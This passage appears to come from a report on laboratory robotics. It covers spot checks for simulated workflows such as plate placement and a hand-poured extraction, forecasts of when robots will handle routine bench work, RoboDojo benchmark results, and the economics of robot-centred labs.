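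There is also some physical evidence for work of this kind. Darvish and colleagues developed movements in simulation for placing a tip rack, a reservoir and another rack on a liquid handler's deck. A real arm then carried out these movements without further training. The researchers report no success rate. They ran the arm in a mode that yields slightly on contact, which helps with small position errors.

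Success in simulation supports the claim that the system can plan the workflow and that a laboratory with suitable holders could probably make the workflow run after calibration. It does not show how reliably the workflow would run.

The most useful spot check is to have the real arm put a plate into the tightest holder from varied starting positions, because simulators are least reliable when modelling close contact. If the arm does this 59 times without a failure, the assessor can be 95% confident that it succeeds at least 95% of the time. The test takes about an hour at one placement a minute. This is still a modest result, because an arm with a 95% success rate would complete four placements in a row only 81% of the time.

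Two quicker checks cover errors that the placement test would miss. The plate reader can show from the colour whether each well received the right amount of dye. Someone can also rotate the plate 180 degrees before a run to see whether the system detects the error before pipetting. Repeating the arm's movements through empty space would add little, because simulators already predict them well.

If the arm fails the placement test, the system may still be able to run the workflow with a person carrying the plate. The assessor should therefore report that the arm can't yet place the plate, without concluding that the model can't run the workflow.

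### A hand-poured extraction

An extraction moves a substance from one liquid into another that doesn't mix with it. For example, cooking oil can take up some of the orange pigment in carrot juice. Someone pours both liquids into a separatory funnel (a glass vessel with a tap at the bottom), closes it, shakes it and waits for the layers to separate. They then drain the watery layer and shut the tap just before the oil reaches it.

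Almost every step depends on something that current simulators omit or simplify. RoboGenesis would use a rule to move the liquid, and Darvish and colleagues acknowledge that digital twins have trouble with interactions between several phases, such as oil and water. Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *LAB2SIM*, point out that a simulated funnel can have the right shape and a tap that turns, yet lack the internal channel that lets liquid out. They built equipment with working channels and demonstrated drainage controlled by the tap. It is also hard to know when to close the tap, because droplets that haven't settled may blur the boundary between the liquids.

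Results for the separate steps on physical robots are mixed. In Tang and colleagues' trials, a robot controlled by π0.5 placed a funnel on a round-bottom flask 20% of the time. It poured from a graduated cylinder into the flask in 78% of trials that began with the cylinder in its hand, but in none of the 50 trials where it had to pick up the cylinder first. Ren and colleagues' arm, which had a simple gripper, inserted and removed a funnel in 80% of trials on a clear bench.

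Success in simulation supports the claim that the system knows the order of the steps and can move simulated glassware through them, but not that it can perform a real extraction. Failure in simulation does not show that it cannot, because a person could do the pouring by following the model's instructions.

Spot checks should begin with the step whose real success rate is most uncertain. The ranges below are illustrative guesses that an assessor might make before testing.

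| Step | Lowest plausible success rate | Highest plausible success rate | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying the funnel | 85% | 98% | 1.2 |
| Pouring into its neck | 40% | 90% | 2.3 |
| Draining to the boundary | 10% | 80% | 8 |

Multiplying these gives an overall success rate between 3% and 71%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the draining, so the assessor should test it first. A person can fill the funnel and let the layers settle, so that failures at earlier steps don't use up trials. After each attempt, the assessor checks the drained liquid for oil and measures how much of the watery layer is left in the funnel. Ten trials are enough to tell a 10% success rate from an 80% one, because a robot with the lower rate would almost never succeed five or more times, and a robot with the higher rate would almost never succeed fewer than five times.

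The next check would be pouring into the neck, with a balance under the funnel and a tray to catch spills. To learn what the model could achieve with a person's help, the assessor can skip the robot and ask people who have never done an extraction to follow the model's instructions with carrot juice and oil. The assessor could then compare their results with those of a second group using an ordinary textbook to see how much of their success came from the model.

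## Forecasting when laboratory robots will handle ordinary bench work

Forecasting when laboratory robots will handle ordinary bench work requires a test that someone could apply on a given date. A robot might have to succeed at a single task, such as racking a tube, 99% of the time. Or it might have to work a full day without intervention, or run a new protocol correctly without an engineer's help. Robots could pass these tests many years apart.

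### How the date depends on the definition

Robots already succeed at some single tasks 99% of the time. For *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) interviewed roboticists and put the reliability of warehouse robots that pick varied items at over 99%. They also describe a robot from the company DYNA that folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human help. That run passed both the single-task test and the full-day test, but only for napkins. About five napkins came out badly, but that kind of failure doesn't stop a robot the way a dropped vial can.

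Laboratory robots running fixed procedures have also come fairly close to working a full day without an error. At the error rate the Liverpool system had reached by July 2019, about 61% of days would be error-free.

For less predictable work, 99% per step is far from enough. Suppose a robot carries out 500 handling steps a day and every failure needs a rescue. If each step fails with probability $\varepsilon$, the chance of a day without a rescue is $(1-\varepsilon)^{500}$. That is 0.7% when $\varepsilon = 0.01$. To get through 90% of days, the robot can fail only about once in 4,750 steps, or $\varepsilon = 0.00021$. If engineers halve the failure rate every $T$ years, the time between the two milestones is

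$$t = T \log_2\frac{0.01}{0.00021} \approx 5.6\,T$$

That is 5.6 years if the rate halves annually and 2.8 years if it halves every six months. Nobody appears to have measured $T$ for laboratory robots, so a forecaster has to guess it.

A robot that reliably runs one protocol may not be able to take on new ones. On a scale of laboratory autonomy published by HEAL Security, a Level 1 robot can run one protocol unmonitored after a scientist has programmed and debugged it. At Level 2, several scientists each define their own protocols. The Liverpool robot was close to Level 1 in 2019, but that is little help in forecasting when a laboratory could give a robot a different protocol every morning.

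Public forecasts also vary with the definition. In October 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus (2024) expected robots to match kindergartners at building with LEGO in March 2027 and expected a reliable general household robot in August 2032, with a range from 2029 to 2038 for the household robot. In June 2026, forecasters on Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* estimated August 2030. A month later, another group on Metaculus expected robots to build a small house on their own by August 2032, the same month as the household robot. Building a house seems much harder, so the matching dates probably reflect the small number of forecasters (31 and 53) more than real knowledge.

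None of these questions is about a laboratory. The one about building a computer comes closest because the task involves connectors and tight spaces, and the forecasters list the need for millimetre-scale precision as a reason for delay.

### Who expects what

In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, gave a median estimate of 2030 for robots that run households on their own. He expects a "self-improvement flywheel", in which robots collect data as they work and that data makes the next robots better. Physical Intelligence needs investors and customers to believe forecasts like this, but Levine also sees unpublished results.

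The roboticist Rodney Brooks is far more sceptical. His *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) forecasts that the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. Brooks too has commercial interests, having founded companies that sell robots that don't need hands, namely cleaning robots and wheeled warehouse robots.

Both forecasts could be wrong for laboratories, even if they are right about homes. According to Robotics and Automation News (2025), Brooks regards industrial grippers and suction as the only robust options at scale. The laboratory robots with the longest track records use grippers, so weak artificial hands are a bigger obstacle to a humanoid technician than to an arm that moves plates.

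People closer to the bench tend to forecast the order in which tasks will be automated rather than a date. Carroll (2026), in *For automation the wet lab has an incredibly long tail*, predicts that automation will advance one high-volume procedure at a time, and that most other laboratory tasks will follow only around the time robots can do skilled trades such as plumbing, or later. Singhal, of the laboratory-software company Benchling, doubts that people will ever fully leave the lab (R&D World, *Benchling bets lab automation can ground AI co-scientists in the physical world*). Benchling would sell software whether or not they did, so it has a less obvious commercial interest in this forecast than most forecasters have in theirs.

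Mahajan concluded in February 2026 that robots able to notice and correct their own errors were quite close, while robots that could learn any protocol by watching a video were quite far away.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Brooks has reviewed a set of 2018 predictions every year and judges them slightly too optimistic overall. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a mid-2026 update, counts two of the robotics predictions as settled ahead of time: that no robot before 2028 would physically help elderly people with several tasks, and that none before then would carry a package from a vehicle into a house.

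This is a good record, but Brooks scores his own predictions, and "no earlier than" predictions are fairly safe because they fail only if a technology arrives early. The 2018 prediction about dexterous hands is riskier. It says they will become generally available between 2030 and 2040, so it could fail if they arrive either before or after that period.

Forecasters became less confident about household robots during 2025. On the prediction market Manifold, the estimated chance of a reliable, general household robot before 2030 fell from 67% in January to 49% in December (*Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*). On Metaculus, the estimated chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn from video will sell for under $20,000 before 2030 rose from 45% in October 2025 to 74% in July 2026 (*Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning*).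 The forecasts come from different sites and periods, but together they suggest that people expect cheap robots sooner than reliable ones.

Laboratory automation has its own failed prediction. Transcriptic, founded in 2012, set out to let customers run experiments in its automated laboratory over the internet. It merged with another company, changed its name, and closed in 2023. A similar company, Emerald Cloud Lab, still operates with about 170 employees, though customers have to contact it before using it.

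More recent forecasts have already become partly outdated. Mahajan warned that the essay's caution might be out of date within a year, and part of it was, because by November 2026 the agent in *Self-Building Labs* was designing an experiment and writing its own handling procedures. The caution about general dexterity still applies, since GPT-6 Astra had just failed every attempt to insert a real plug.

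### What could speed progress up or slow it down

General models are the best reason to expect faster progress. Rivière and Denain cite a Toyota Research Institute comparison between single-task models and a model trained first on broad data and then on specific tasks. In 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated runs, the broadly trained model matched or beat the single-task models on nearly every task. If that holds for laboratories, each new task should need less training, and pooled recordings from many laboratories would help all of them.

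Cheaper hardware probably matters less. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that output of humanoids was doubling every six months in 2025, from a base of only about 16,000. Laboratories mostly use robot arms, whose output was doubling only every eight years. A common arm costs $25,000 to $35,000. By Mahajan's estimate, setting up a moderately complex protocol takes an automation engineer 40 hours, or about $4,000, so setting up eight new protocols costs about as much as the arm.

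The main reasons for scepticism are robots' limited sense of touch, their unreliability and the slowness of physical testing. Physical Intelligence's robot turned a key in a lock without any force sensing, but its success rate averaged only about 52% across a set of similarly hard tasks. Rivière and Denain found that few demonstrations include unfamiliar objects or places, and they advise against assuming that a skill will transfer unless someone has shown that it does.

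Testing is slow even when the robot works. To be 95% confident that a robot fails less than once in 4,750 steps, engineers need about 14,000 steps without a failure. Developers can test a language model on that many text questions in an afternoon, but a robot doing one step a minute needs ten days of nonstop operation, and engineers may have to start again after changing the gripper or the software.

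### The jump on RoboDojo

The best score on RoboDojo's simulated tasks rose from 8.8% in July 2026 to 81.9% in October, but the conditions changed as well.

| What controlled the simulated robot | Step limit | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Best trained policy, July | Normal | 8.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra without demonstrations | Normal | 15.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra with demonstrations | Normal | 29.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra with demonstrations and a learned controller | Normal | 49.2% |
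| GPT-6 Astra with demonstrations | Up to ten times normal | 81.9% |
| Expert people | Normal | 76.0% |

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports 49.2%, an official leaderboard result, alongside the higher figure. The 49.2% is fairer to compare with July and is still more than five times the earlier record. Much of the gain came from a general model that detected its mistakes and changed its approach, which earlier policies rarely managed. This is a real advance, but it does not put Astra ahead of people, because the experts had no extra steps.

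Any extrapolation depends heavily on which figure is used. Suppose the rise continues at the same rate for another three months on a log-odds scale, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which keeps the success rate $p$ below 100%. A rise from 8.8% to 81.9% gives a predicted success rate of 99.5%. If the second figure is 49.2% instead, the prediction is 91%, with a failure rate about 20 times as high.

Neither line predicts physical progress. The October study did not repeat RoboDojo's physical tasks, so there is no later result to compare with July's best physical score of 12.8%. In Chen and colleagues' July physical trials, ten policies failed all 100 attempts to insert a charger and all 100 to cap a pen. Astra's simulated success was also lowest in the group of tasks that had no demonstrations of their own, even with extra steps, and a laboratory that invents a new protocol would likewise have no demonstrations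 of it.

### Which abilities are likely to come first

Here, an ability counts as routine when a laboratory can set it up on its own equipment without a robotics team. The dates below are rough judgements based on the evidence in this and earlier sections, and the later dates are especially uncertain.

| Ability | Likely to be routine | Measure to watch | Result that would bring the date forward |
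|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and device control | 2027–2029 | New protocols that run correctly on real machines with no engineer's edits | 45 of 50, in laboratories that did not build the system |
| Rigid pick-and-place | 2027–2030 | Failures per 1,000 transfers with unfamiliar racks and vials | 3,000 transfers without a failure |
| Seeing glassware | 2028–2032 | Grasps of wet, crowded vessels that are absent from the training images | 300 grasps without a failure |
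| Precise insertion | 2029–2034 | Real insertions into unfamiliar fittings within a few minutes | 95 of 100, with no practice on those fittings |
| Soft materials | 2030–2038 | Tubing attached and plate seals peeled on a real robot | 90 of 100 for several types of each |
| Unattended reliability on changing work | After 2032 | Rescues per month, from a published log | Fewer than one a month across ten or more protocols |

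Planning comes first because language models already do much of it. Handling rigid objects comes next, because warehouses have shown that high reliability is possible and Astra already does it well on real robots. Glassware should follow fairly soon because rendered images and real recordings both help, although wet and scratched vessels have had little testing.

Insertion is harder to forecast. Rivière and Denain describe a system that inserted four types of rigid connector every time, at 27 seconds each, and the battery maker CATL says its humanoids plug in flexible battery cables with 99% reliability. Robots can already insert parts they have practised on, so the date depends on whether the skill carries over to new fittings. If no real robot can reliably insert RoboDojo's charger by the end of 2027, the estimate for insertion should move later.

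Robots may be able to handle some soft materials well before others. DYNA's robots folded more than 200,000 towels for commercial customers in three months, which suggests that robots can learn to handle one uniform soft item with large amounts of practice. Plate seals are also uniform, but a laboratory's tubing varies widely in size and stiffness.

Reliable unattended operation comes last because it depends on all the other abilities and takes longest to test. Any count of human interventions has to include remote ones, since a laboratory could look autonomous while a technician corrected its robots through a camera all night. Brooks points out that Waymo's driverless taxis similarly rely on staff who send them commands remotely and on gig workers who close doors that passengers leave open.

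### Laboratories built around robots

Warehouse picking became reliable partly because companies could design the workplace around the robot. Laboratories can do the same, and their robots could then do useful work autonomously before they have general dexterity. At Ginkgo Bioworks, Riddle saw one-armed machines in glass cases that looked nothing like people. Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, told Pharmaceutical Technology that a conventional automated cell has to keep repeating the same experiment, while bench work is flexible but manual. He wants scientists to be able to order any experiment, the way a passenger tells a Waymo where to go.

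On its earnings call for the last quarter of 2025, Ginkgo Bioworks said it would gradually close its own benches and move more of the work to one automated laboratory in Boston. Outsiders can check whether it carries out this plan, but Ginkgo also sells the equipment, so it has a strong reason to present the move as a success.

Cost is one objection. If setting up a protocol costs $S$, and each run costs $c_p$ by hand and $c_r$ by robot, automation pays off after

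$$n = \frac{S}{c_p - c_r}$$

runs. With Mahajan's $4,000 for set-up and illustrative costs of $30 by hand and $10 by robot, that is 200 runs. Many research protocols change long before then. If a language model cut the set-up cost to $400, the figure would fall to 20 runs, and much more bench work would be worth automating with today's arms. But this ignores the price of the equipment, and Mahajan argues that large integrated systems raise the amount of work a laboratory needs to justify them.

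The other objection is the variety of bench work. Carroll once bought a fresh coconut, cracked it open in the laboratory and filtered the water for an experiment on plant cells. No automated laboratory would have a station for that. Singhal estimates that about a third of experiments are one-off work that may never repay the cost of automation, another third are repetitive enough to automate in-house, and the rest make sense to send to an outside company.

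Transcriptic's failure also suggests that the variety of work can be a bigger problem than the robots. Automation engineers told Mahajan that the machinery has not changed much since then. One explanation is that the service was too general, so customers had to buy their own enzymes, ship them to the laboratory and work out remotely whose mistake had ruined a run. Plasmidsaurus, which at first sequenced almost only small loops of DNA, took over most of its market and then added services one at a time.

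If Ginkgo closes its benches and still accepts unusual experiments at a reasonable price, redesign will have gone further than Carroll expects. But Ginkgo could also close them by offering fewer types of experiments, which would move the unusual work to benches in other labs.
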